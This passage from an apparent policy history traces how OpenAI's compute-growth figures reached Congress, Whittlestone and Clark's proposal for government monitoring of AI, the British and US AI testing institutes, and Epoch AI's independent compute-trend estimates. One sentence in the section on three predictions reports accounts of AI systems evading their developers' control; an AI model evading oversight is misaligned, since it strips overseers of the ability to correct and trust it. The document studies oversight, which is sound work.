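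The numbers probably also made OpenAI's policy team more credible, although none of the researchers listed this as a goal. Clark complained in 2019 that the government had too few technical experts for useful conversations with industry, and that this made companies cautious with officials. Hernandez said that measuring AI would help governments build connections in industry. A witness with original data is more useful at a hearing than one with only opinions, and OpenAI cited the 300,000-fold figure in its testimony in both 2018 and 2019.

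### What Congress did with the figure in 2018

According to the transcript of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in June 2018, Brockman called measurement OpenAI's "primary recommendation". Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress, was on the same panel. He said that AI as capable as a person was unlikely for decades, if it ever came.

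Representative Daniel Lipinski asked the two men to explain their disagreement. Brockman said the growth in compute meant nobody could rule out such AI coming soon, though it didn't show that it would. Persons answered that many in the field were "mildly skeptical", because human intelligence is hard to define and harder to imitate. Hernandez hoped to improve this kind of argument. The growth in compute gave Brockman a concrete reason for his view, but it didn't address Persons's objection about the difficulty of the problem.

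Representative Elizabeth Esty responded to the number by saying that the advances made Moore's law "look puny in comparison", then asked about diversity among AI developers and about ethics. Representative Jerry McNerney asked what a measure of AI progress would look like. Brockman suggested standard environments for testing robots and competitions on problems that agencies wanted solved, and said existing agencies could run them. These would have been useful, but they would not have measured progress across the whole field. Members of Congress evidently heard the number, but the hearing is weak evidence that it changed what they wanted to do.

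### From fellowships to computing

OpenAI's early requests on behalf of universities were mostly about people. In April 2018 Clark told Congress that applications for AI doctorates at the University of California, Berkeley, had risen from 474 in 2011 to 2,229 in 2018, while the number of students admitted had risen from 13 to 46. He asked for more funded PhD places. Brockman cited the new compute analysis in his testimony that June but still did not ask for computing resources for universities.

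The first proposal for computing was a narrower one, made in June 2019, when OpenAI (2019) answered a request for comments from NIST by proposing an "AI Safety Testbed". It would have had a dedicated computing cluster, a small robotics laboratory and a set of simulated environments open to everyone, including companies. In one kind of environment, a virtual world full of hazards, a system would have to learn its task without causing damage. The cluster was for testing systems, so it would have been little help to a university group that wanted to train its own large model.

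In the same letter, OpenAI asked NIST to set standards for forecasts about AI. A good forecast would give the probability of a clearly defined event by a deadline. OpenAI's example was a 5% chance that Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria before 1 January 2020. Forecasters would build a track record, scored by a rule such as the Brier score, so that agencies could tell whose predictions deserved attention.

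| Date | Request | What OpenAI wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Brockman to the Senate | More money for basic research, more AI academics |
| April 2018 | Clark to the House | More PhD fellowships, government measurement |
| June 2018 | Brockman to the House | Government measurement, international coordination |
| June 2019 | Comments to NIST | A computing cluster for safety tests, forecasting standards |
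| June 2019 | Clark to the House | More money for academic AI research and for NIST |
| November 2019 | Addendum to the compute analysis | More money for academic research, because it needed more computing |
| May 2020 | Efficiency analysis | Money specifically for academic computing |

The clearest request came in 2020, when OpenAI asked for academics to have enough computing to "replicate, reproduce, and extend industry research", and presented this as a conclusion from its 2018 analysis. In his interview the same month, Hernandez argued that if companies run experiments that universities can't afford, academics can't check the results, and the two groups start to study different things.

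Koehler replied that people already knew private firms had more resources. They did, but the graph added an estimate of how fast costs were rising. That rate makes the request harder to satisfy than it sounds. If costs grow tenfold a year, a budget that could pay for one of the largest experiments would cover about a tenth of one a year later and a hundredth after two years, and cheaper chips would barely change this.

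Checking older results is a much more realistic goal for universities than keeping up with the largest companies. Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was a reasonable price for training GPT-3. If the compute needed for the same result halved every 16 months, as it had for image recognition, the cost would fall below $1 million in three years even if chips got no cheaper. OpenAI's evidence therefore supports public computing for replication better than it supports public computing for matching those companies.

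In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic measured the problem directly and found that academia's share of large experiments was falling. The 2018 graph had shown only that the experiments were getting bigger.

### The National AI Research Resource

A US law that took effect in January 2021 ordered a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared computing resource for AI research. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), a business lobby, supported the work that October. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Initial Findings and Recommendations of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2023) collects 23 responses that companies, academics and civil society groups sent in 2022 about the task force's interim report.

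The National Science Foundation began a NAIRR pilot in January 2024 with resources from federal agencies and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which offered access to their models. In 2023 and again in 2025, members of Congress introduced a bill to make NAIRR permanent, and in 2025 the foundation invited proposals for a centre to run it. The pilot gave academics some of what Hernandez had wanted, but he had argued that private companies shouldn't own all the particle accelerators, and academics who depend on a company's donation are in a weak position to check that company's work.

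How much of this came from the measurements is uncertain. Stanford HAI's white paper *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021) lists Clark, by then at Anthropic, among its external participants, so there is a documented personal link. The white paper came out after Congress had ordered the task force, so it could have influenced NAIRR's design but not the decision to plan it.

The compute graph plausibly helped persuade Congress. OpenAI had presented it to House members twice before the law passed, and had publicly drawn the right conclusion from it. But others wanted the same thing for their own reasons. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had sat beside Brockman at the 2018 hearing and said that AI was too important "to be owned by private interests alone". By early 2020 she and John Etchemendy, Stanford's former provost, were calling for a national research cloud. Both also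 took part in the 2021 white paper. Showing that OpenAI's numbers made the difference would require stronger evidence, such as a statement from one of the law's sponsors crediting them.

NAIRR is also an easy test of the theory, because universities would get computing, chip makers and cloud companies would get business, and nobody would have to stop doing anything. Even if the graph helped, that is little evidence that a measurement could persuade officials to accept a policy with powerful opponents.

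The evidence of influence on NIST is thinner. An executive order of February 2019 required NIST to plan for standards that would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI, so NIST asked for comments. The resulting plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), came out two months after OpenAI's letter. The order had already set the subject, so even close agreement between the letter and the plan would not show that OpenAI had changed NIST's mind.

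### Objections to the strategy

A chart of rapid growth also attracts people who want more growth. Hernandez said that the head of a chip company such as Nvidia could show the compute graph to investors as proof of demand, and that the graph was much easier to interpret for that purpose than for predicting when powerful AI would arrive. Politicians can also read it as a reason to race. At the 2018 hearing, Representative Randy Weber asked whether losing dominance in AI would put the United States in a really bad spot, and all three witnesses said yes.

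Brockman thought OpenAI couldn't do much to change the timeline, because so many others were working on the technology. This is a fair defence of the 2018 graph. Hernandez put private investment in AI startups at $7 billion in 2012 and $40 billion in 2018, and most of that rise must have come before the graph. The large labs also knew how much compute they were using. The defence is weaker for the scaling laws, which lowered the risk of investing in large models because developers could use them to predict roughly how much a model would improve with more compute.

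Another objection is that people measure what is easy to count and neglect what matters. Hernandez thought the best argument that AI progress was slow was that researchers mostly measured it on problems that weren't the most important ones. His main example was sample efficiency, or how few examples a system can learn from. OpenAI's Dota 2 system played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. A system that needs so much practice is useless for a task with only a hundred examples in the world, and the training-compute graph doesn't show whether this is improving. He recommended taking seriously both the view that progress was fast and the view that it was slow, and asking how each new piece of evidence bears on them.

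Clark's testimony partly answers this objection. In 2018 he listed things that nobody was measuring well, including the progress of self-driving cars, whose makers kept their figures secret, and how ready AI was for use in healthcare. In 2019 he asked for tests of bias in systems already on sale and for a publicly funded equivalent of weather forecasting for AI. An official would probably have found these measurements more useful than a compute trend. But Congress got the compute graph because OpenAI could produce it from published papers, while the other measurements required public money or access to company data.

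The objection about self-interest is harder to dismiss. If a company defines how governments measure its industry, it can favour measures that suit its own strengths, and officials may come to rely on its staff to interpret them. In a footnote to his 2019 testimony, Clark said he could be blunt because OpenAI sold no commercial products and so had no business for regulators to harm. Earlier that year, OpenAI had created an arm to raise money from investors in exchange for capped returns, and it began selling access to GPT-3 a year later. It also used the measurements to recruit, ending both posts with an invitation to apply for jobs.

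OpenAI's staff repeatedly asked the government to build its own measurement capacity, which suggests that the company did not want to control the measurements. Clark proposed an agency to lead the work. But Hernandez hoped that governments would copy the lab's examples, and officials who start by copying will inherit the lab's choice of what to measure. They would need enough expertise of their own to decide that something else mattered more.

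## The proposal that governments monitor AI development

When Clark asked Congress in 2018 to have the government measure AI, he left open most of what officials should count and how they would use the results. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) contains a detailed answer. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Clark was by then at Anthropic. They thanked Amodei and Hernandez, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts.

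### Why AI kept surprising governments

Whittlestone and Clark began with problems that governments had noticed too late. Companies such as Clearview AI had spread face recognition widely, deepfake tools had made videos easier to manipulate, and products on the market showed harmful biases. Whittlestone and Clark blamed a lack of detailed and timely information. Governments usually learned about AI by convening experts, which was slow, and officials who aren't watching the field may not know when to convene them.

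Much of the information needed for monitoring already existed. Researchers posted their papers openly and reported scores on shared benchmarks, and the technologies causing problems in 2021 had been in development for well over a decade. A government could turn this material into regular statistics, as it does with prices when it calculates inflation.

The paper also cites the scaling laws as a "high-level indication" of what future systems will be able to do. This overstates their predictive value, because they predict loss rather than specific abilities. Early warning is therefore harder than a reader of the 2021 paper might have thought.

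### From single audits to continuous testing

Whittlestone and Clark defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty. Monitoring means repeating a measurement over time so that officials can notice changes and act on them. For example, a government could track how quickly AI tools for attacking and defending computer systems improve. If the attacking tools were improving much faster, it could fund more work on defence.

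Their model case was face recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. (Their paper lists five companies, but the 2018 audit covered only IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. Amazon and Kairos were in a follow-up a year later.) In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. It also published 1,200 pages of technical analysis identifying problems in particular systems.

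In such a test, NIST runs each developer's software on photographs the developer has not seen and counts the errors separately for each group. One kind of error is a false match, in which the software mistakes two people for the same person. This might happen for 1 in 10,000 pairs of photographs from one group and 1 in 1,000 pairs from another. Buyers can compare the systems because they are all tested on the same photographs, and NIST does not need to know how the software works.

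Whittlestone and Clark described both projects as periodic audits and wanted continuous results instead, because developers keep updating their products and a system that met a limit on bias in January might exceed it by June. They also expected regular publicity to push companies to reduce the disparities, as publicity had with IBM. Gender Shades had built on an earlier NIST dataset and method, so public spending on measurement had already helped outside researchers.

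Face recognition is unusually easy to test. The software does one job, each answer is either right or wrong, and the tester needs only the finished product. A language model can do thousands of jobs, and researchers disagree about how to measure bias in its writing. NIST is now extending its testing anyway. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas through its new AI Technology Evaluation.

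### What officials would watch, and what for

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor the AI systems already in use and the new abilities emerging from research. Officials would test systems in use for bias, for robustness (whether a system still works in unfamiliar conditions) and for abilities that someone could misuse. They would track research by counting papers, following benchmark scores, and measuring inputs such as data, compute and funding. They could also study one field closely. Britain's health service, for instance, might assess AI for medical diagnosis and find out which of its own data would help improve it.

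Some of the best measures would combine existing ones. ImageNet has harder variants, including one of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. If systems improve from 80% to 90% on the original photographs but stay at 40% on the renditions, their ability is growing faster than their robustness. A regulator might want to know this before anyone uses them in cars.

Other fields had no good measure. Robots are expensive to test, and laboratories differ too much for easy comparison. Amazon ran an annual contest from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them. As Whittlestone and Clark understood it, the company ended the contest because progress had been slower than it hoped. That is a good argument for public measurement, since an official planning for job losses needs to know when progress in robotics is slow.

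They described six uses for the results:

| Use | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking compliance | Test whether an updated product still meets a limit on bias |
| Ranking products | Publish a list of the fairest systems, or an efficiency label like Energy Star |
| Standardising assessments | Define how to test high-risk systems, so that companies do not mark their own work |
| Comparing countries | Find the research areas in which a country leads or lags |
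| Directing research money | Fund a promising field that few people work on |
| Early warning | Notice a jump in published work on hacking, or heavy use of compute |

To decide how to spend research money, officials would compare the number of papers in a field with its progress on benchmarks. Fast progress with few papers suggests a good opportunity, while little progress despite many papers suggests that researchers are stuck and may need more targeted help. Like the AI Index, this method would tend to overlook fields with no benchmark, though the proposal also includes money for creating new benchmarks.

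Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the central work themselves. Outside researchers could carry out parts of it, but officials would set the aims and keep the main datasets and search tools. An in-house team would learn what policymakers needed, and its members could advise other departments.

Whittlestone and Clark worried about creating a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government" and whose findings wouldn't inform any particular decision, so they recommended starting with small pilots. Each would address a named policy problem and involve officials who wanted the answer. One pilot would identify groups of people left out of AI datasets and pay to fill the gaps. Others would record harms caused by AI across a country, count the systems in use in each industry, or track how much of the world's talent, data and compute each organisation controls.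 This was sensible advice, though a pilot designed around a question officials already have is unlikely to reveal a danger that none of them has thought of.

### Watching compute from outside

For early warning, Whittlestone and Clark suggested monitoring where developers were using large amounts of compute. They argued that a language model's potential for both benefit and harm depends on the compute used to develop it, so the heaviest users are probably building the most capable systems. But in a footnote they said that governments should not seek more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer could expect. They made some allowance for security, where companies and governments might share confidential information about emerging threats.

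In 2021 these two positions were just about compatible, because officials could estimate compute from published papers, as OpenAI had in 2018. But a paper normally comes out after training has finished, so officials can't use it to learn about a model still in training. Developers can also leave out the compute figure. In March 2023, less than two years after the proposal, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, one of the world's most important models, omitted the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, used this as an example of why a government should not depend on what companies choose to publish.

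In an earlier proposal, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage and dozens of co-authors, including Clark, looked for ways to verify what AI developers say about their work. They recommended that one or more labs account in great detail for the compute used in a single project and report whether others could adopt the method. The figures would have been much better than an outsider's estimates, but a lab would have had to volunteer to produce them.

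Later proposals asked companies to report to the government. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, from the policy research group GovAI, suggested a voluntary pilot. Leading labs would tell Britain's Office for Artificial Intelligence how much compute their largest models needed and how those models performed on tests of their abilities, before and during deployment.

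The Ada Lovelace Institute took its definitions of measurement and monitoring from the 2021 paper but asked for more than the paper did. It suggested requiring companies to disclose information such as compute in a standard form, and proposed that the government ask leading labs to tell it when they began large training runs. Only the notice of training runs would give officials time to prepare before a model existed. The institute also put more emphasis on regulators for particular industries, because a hospital regulator can interpret a failure in a diagnostic tool better than a central office can.

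Meanwhile, Clark was working on shared definitions at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, where he co-chaired expert groups on classifying AI systems and on computing capacity. The classification group's framework, published in 2022, describes an AI system by the people it affects, its economic setting, its data, its model and its task. It addresses the first problem listed at the AI Index's 2019 workshop, how to define AI.

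### The institute Britain built

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The prime minister's representative for the summit was Matt Clifford, an investor who had interviewed Whittlestone and Clark on his podcast about their paper. They also thank him in the paper for his comments, so at least one person involved knew the proposal well. But the institute mainly tests the most advanced models before their release, which requires the kind of access that the footnote had ruled out.

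*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credited the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through these tests. The institute also attracted skilled staff despite paying less than companies do, as Whittlestone and Clark had hoped an in-house team would. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help, and several use the institute's free testing software.

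The AI Security Institute also does some monitoring of the kind the 2021 paper describes. It compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, and found that through most of 2025 the leading open models performed about as well as closed models released 6 to 10 months earlier. For two recent open models, the gap was only 4 to 7 months. A government that sees a dangerous ability in a closed model may therefore have less time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability. The ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models, so the change could be partly due to chance.

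The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

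The White House dropped its request 17 days later. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) presented this as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. A foreign government had still been able to interrupt the institute's main source of information with a request. The more modest system of 2021 relied on public data and products already on sale, so it would have been much harder to interrupt.

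Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. The institute has not sought regulatory power. In October its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) promised expert help with industry standards and said the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements. This approach may keep companies willing to cooperate, but it leaves the decision to act on a worrying result with ministers and the companies.

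### Weaker testing in Washington, legal powers in Brussels

The United States created its own institute inside NIST in 2023. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News) that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lost the job within days of starting, and the next resigned after a few months.

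NIST had earlier signed agreements that gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that these agreements did not cover every leading company or require anyone to publish the results.

In June 2026 President Trump added another voluntary system by executive order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory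 licensing or approval.

The public could not learn which models the order covered from either the order or the rules that followed. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch the agency's mistakes. Liu proposed adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers.

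Secrecy is reasonable for some of this work, since a public test of hacking ability could help attackers. Whittlestone and Clark had expected some security monitoring to use classified data. But classified results can't embarrass a company into fixing its product, the way the face recognition audits did, or help a customer choose a safer one.

The EU AI Office, set up by the European Commission in 2024, has a legal right of access that the British institute lacks. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to start fining those developers in August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models above a compute threshold.

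### Closer to the developers, further from the users

Governments became much more directly involved with AI developers than the 2021 proposal had envisaged. Besides testing models before release, the US government once made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, as the Congressional Research Service noted. Some proposals would go further. Amodei called for evaluators inside AI labs in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would station government evaluators there (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

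*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need this access so they can tell when to restrain AI development before catastrophically dangerous systems exist. It recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, along with protection for whistleblowers. The 2021 footnote offered a customer's view of a product, which comes too late for that purpose.

Whittlestone and Clark gave priority to deployed systems, but governments have done much less about those. The Ada Lovelace Institute said that in most cases governments do not know whether their courts and utility companies use AI. Testing the newest model from a leading lab does not help with this, because a court might use an old model inside another company's software, and the harm could come from how its staff use the answers.

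Publicity may explain part of this neglect, since a dangerous new model gets news coverage that a count of AI systems in local courts does not. Tracking the use of AI is also harder than tracking its development, because a few companies build the most advanced models while thousands of organisations use them. An institute with limited staff can therefore cover a much larger share of the leading developers than of the users.

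Officials pay attention to CAISI, so the failure that Whittlestone and Clark warned about hasn't happened in quite the form they expected. Critics instead worry that the White House is too close to the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News reported that the White House had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. The paper's advice on connecting a measurement body to policymakers offers little help with protecting that body from political interference.

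### Three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark predicted three things that would happen if governments did not adopt a proposal like theirs. Governments did little until 2023 and then adopted parts of it, so events since then only partly test the predictions.

The first prediction in "Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development" was that companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to release AI that harmed third parties, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. The part about governments fits 2026 fairly well. ABC News reported that Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" after alarming accounts of AI systems evading their developers' control, and that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. It is harder to show that companies exploited the lack of monitoring, because they might have released the same systems even under close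 monitoring. The prediction is also so vague that almost any harmful AI product would seem to confirm it.

The second prediction has held up best. It was that the information gap between governments and companies would widen, products would surprise policymakers, and hurried, imprecise and uninformed laws would follow. OpenAI's silence about GPT-4 is a clear example of a widening gap. In Europe, the Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers wrote most of the rules for these models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

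The American order of 2026 is a less certain example. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, records that the White House postponed a signing planned for 21 May. Trump signed the order privately twelve days later, after officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30. The order was imprecise, since it did not define the models it covered. But the postponement came from concern about American competitiveness, and better information about AI might not have settled that argument.

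Monitoring might not have prevented surprises about what AI systems could do, because a government that knew as much as the developers could still have shared their ignorance. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, pointed out that regulators normally know less than the companies they oversee, but that in AI even the insiders are still learning what their systems can do. Anthropic, for example, did not know that its own model could predict reoffending until its researchers tested it.

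The third prediction was that others would fill the information gap, most likely organisations that companies paid to measure what suited them. This was already partly true. OpenAI had supplied the best-known figure for the growth of compute, AI companies had helped fund the AI Index, and one of the two people making the prediction was a co-founder of an AI company. Others later filled the gap, but philanthropic foundations paid for much of their work.

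## Trend measurement moves to independent groups

OpenAI added historical data to its compute graph in November 2019 and stopped updating its efficiency tracker in June 2020. Over the next three years, researchers outside the AI companies took over measuring both compute and efficiency. They began with training compute and found that it was no longer doubling every 3.4 months.

### Early signs of a slowdown

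In spring 2021, Lyzhov's *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* added seven newer models to OpenAI's graph. The compute used for the largest training runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. A model that kept to the trend would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. On the trendline that Lohn and Musser later used at CSET, the gap is closer to 50-fold, but either figure supports Lyzhov's conclusion that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it.

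Sevilla and colleagues summarised Lyzhov's result as a doubling time of more than two years, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That rate depends on the estimates for just two models. The ratio is almost 2 with Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero, while Sevilla and colleagues' own dataset lists more compute for AlphaGo Zero than for GPT-3, which would mean no growth. The largest training runs had clearly stopped growing at the old pace, but two uncertain estimates were not enough to establish a new rate.

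Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón counted parameters instead, and reported in June 2021 that the number had doubled every 18 to 24 months in every field from 2000 to 2021. For language models, the doubling time had shortened to between 4 and 8 months after a break in the trend somewhere between 2016 and 2018. Parameter counts are easy to find in papers, but they are a poor substitute for compute. Chinchilla, for example, used the same amount of compute as Gopher but had a quarter as many parameters.

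That September, Lennart Heim published an updated compute graph in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a four-part series that also covered compute governance. Heim and Sevilla then worked together on a much larger study.

### The three eras

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, published in February 2022, covers 123 systems. Its six authors worked at universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and none listed an AI company as an affiliation. They used the two estimation methods from OpenAI's 2018 appendix, and in their acknowledgments they thanked Hernandez, Sastry and Clark, who had started this work and were still helping with it.

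Unlike OpenAI, Sevilla and colleagues published their rule for selecting systems. A system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical significance or use in a notable setting. For papers from 2020 onward, which had not had time to collect citations, the researchers used their own judgment. They put the reasoning for each compute estimate in a public spreadsheet.

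They found these growth rates:

| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| September 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The last two periods overlap. According to Sevilla and colleagues, a few companies began spending far more than everyone else in late 2015, starting with DeepMind on AlphaGo. Their large-scale models used about 100 times as much compute as ordinary models, while the compute used by ordinary models kept growing as before.

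To separate the groups, the researchers compared each model's compute, *C*, with that of models published within 18 months of it:

$$z = \frac{\log C - \text{average of } \log C \text{ for nearby models}}{\text{standard deviation of } \log C \text{ for nearby models}}$$

A model from 2016 or later counted as large-scale if *z* was above 0.76. The researchers first picked out the large models by eye, then chose a cutoff that reproduced their selection. Lower cutoffs gave similar growth rates, and the doubling time for large-scale models rose from 10.3 months to at most 11.6.

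This doesn't establish that there were two separate trends. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 22% of points lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. One of the paper's tables puts 19 of the 79 models from 2016 onward, or 24%, in the large-scale group. The cutoff would therefore have selected a group of about this size even if all the models had belonged to a single trend. Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in the distinction.

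### Why OpenAI found faster growth

The difference between 3.4 and 5.7 months is large for a forecaster. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold at the faster rate and about 1,500-fold at the slower one. Sevilla and colleagues compared the two results by changing the models, the period and the treatment of outliers:

| Sample | Period | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 2012–2017 | 15 | 3.4 months |
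| Sevilla's, all models | September 2012–December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla's, without large-scale models | September 2012–December 2017 | 24 | 4.5 months |
| Sevilla's, all models | September 2012–February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla's, without large-scale models | September 2012–February 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months |

Doubling the number of models hardly changed the result. Removing the large-scale models closed only about two-fifths of the remaining gap, while extending the period closed all of it. With the longer period, including the large-scale models made no difference.

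Compute doubled every 3.7 months before December 2017, and every 4.5 months for all models from then to February 2022. A single line fitted to both periods gives a longer doubling time than either, 5.7 months, because the two separate lines don't meet. The earlier one ends at 10^21 FLOP, and the later one starts at 5 × 10^19, 20 times lower.

The earlier line ends so high partly because the AlphaGo programs, which were exceptionally large, came at the end of OpenAI's period. OpenAI therefore measured the trend when it looked steepest. Without the large-scale models, the drop between the lines is only fivefold. That remaining drop may be noise, since a straight line explains less than half of the variation in either period.

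Sevilla and colleagues preferred a different explanation, that OpenAI had mixed two trends. They argued that two trends fitted developments after 2017 better, and that a sudden change in funding had created the group of large-scale models. But they already knew what had happened after 2017 when they divided the models, so the better fit is weak evidence for their explanation. The longer period is the safer explanation because it doesn't require deciding which models are outliers.

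A government concerned with the very largest models would have overestimated their growth in the years the study covered if it relied on the headline doubling time of six months. Among models that set a new compute record after 2016, compute doubled every 8.5 months, or every 7.5 months without two of the AlphaGo programs. Sevilla and colleagues suggested that the global chip shortage, the difficulty of connecting so many chips, and limited budgets had slowed the largest projects. They also said companies might have trained larger models without telling anyone.

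### From volunteers to an institute

Sevilla and the others had begun collecting data as volunteers in 2021, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. After the success of the compute study, its six authors and a software engineer, Edu Roldán, founded Epoch in April 2022. In June they received $1.96 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)*. By the time of its *2022 impact report*, Epoch had 13 staff, equal to nine full-time posts. Rethink Priorities, a research charity, provided its legal and administrative home.

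*Announcing Epoch* says that Epoch AI's purpose is to work out when and how "transformative" AI will arrive, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. One of its advisers, Tom Davidson, worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded Epoch through its program on risks from advanced AI. Another, Neil Thompson of MIT, had warned in 2020 that AI's need for compute was growing faster than hardware could improve.

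Publishing growth rates could also encourage the growth, an objection people had already raised to OpenAI's graph. A reader of *Announcing Epoch* on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that *The Economist* had used the group's work in an article titled "The blessings of scale". A commenter from Epoch said that staff had dropped a project or removed information at least three times to avoid drawing attention to a topic. Another reply was that companies already had huge incentives to scale up, so public discussion was unlikely to make them invest much more.

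OpenAI had relied on volunteers to update its efficiency tracker, but Epoch AI paid people to collect data. Its database is free to download and now lists more than 3,200 systems from 1950 onward, with estimates of compute, parameters and cost where possible. Epoch's staff also followed OpenAI in studying algorithmic efficiency, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image recognition.

The OECD and Our World in Data had featured the compute study before Epoch announced itself in 2022. Epoch worked with the AI Index on a report about the cost of AI development in 2024 and 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025 policy highlights* (2025) uses Epoch's data to count notable models by who made them. Of those released in 2024, companies working alone produced 55 and universities working alone produced none. Epoch is named directly below the chart, which is better attribution than OpenAI's doubling time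 received on the 2019 highlights page.

Governments also asked for direct help. Epoch advised Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024 and 2025 and the EU AI Office in 2026. Sevilla and Heim co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study of how the AI Act should use training compute, written for the European Commission's research centre.

### Why the labs stopped

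Job changes explain only part of the shift to independent groups. Amodei and Hernandez could have continued the compute series at Anthropic, and Sastry stayed at OpenAI.

It probably mattered more that labs stopped disclosing training details. OpenAI had built its graph from details in other organisations' papers. By 2023 such details were commercially valuable, and OpenAI withheld them for GPT-4. Its researchers knew how much compute OpenAI's models used, but they knew little more about Google's than outsiders did. To publish a graph of the whole industry, they would have had to reveal their employer's figures and guess everyone else's.

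Independent groups also had to work with missing data, but they had no figures of their own to keep confidential, so they could publish estimates for every company and explain their methods.

### Estimating what companies do not disclose

For models with a detailed paper, Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be within a factor of two. They based this on cases where they could apply both of OpenAI's methods. To see how such errors might affect the growth rate, they recalculated it 1,000 times, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between one half and two.

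That test works well when some estimates are too high and others too low, because the errors mostly cancel. It doesn't cover a shared mistake that pushes recent estimates in the same direction. That risk is greater when nobody outside the companies has the real figures.

Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* describes how the group uses satellite images and permits to track the construction, power use and computing capacity of large data centers. This gives an upper limit on how much compute a company could have used, but satellite images cannot show how the company divided it between training, smaller experiments and serving customers.

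Another method starts with what a model costs to run. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind on the forum LessWrong, showed some of the reasoning in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The guess combines the number of parameters, *N*, with the number of training tokens per parameter, *r*. The number of tokens is *rN*, so the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives

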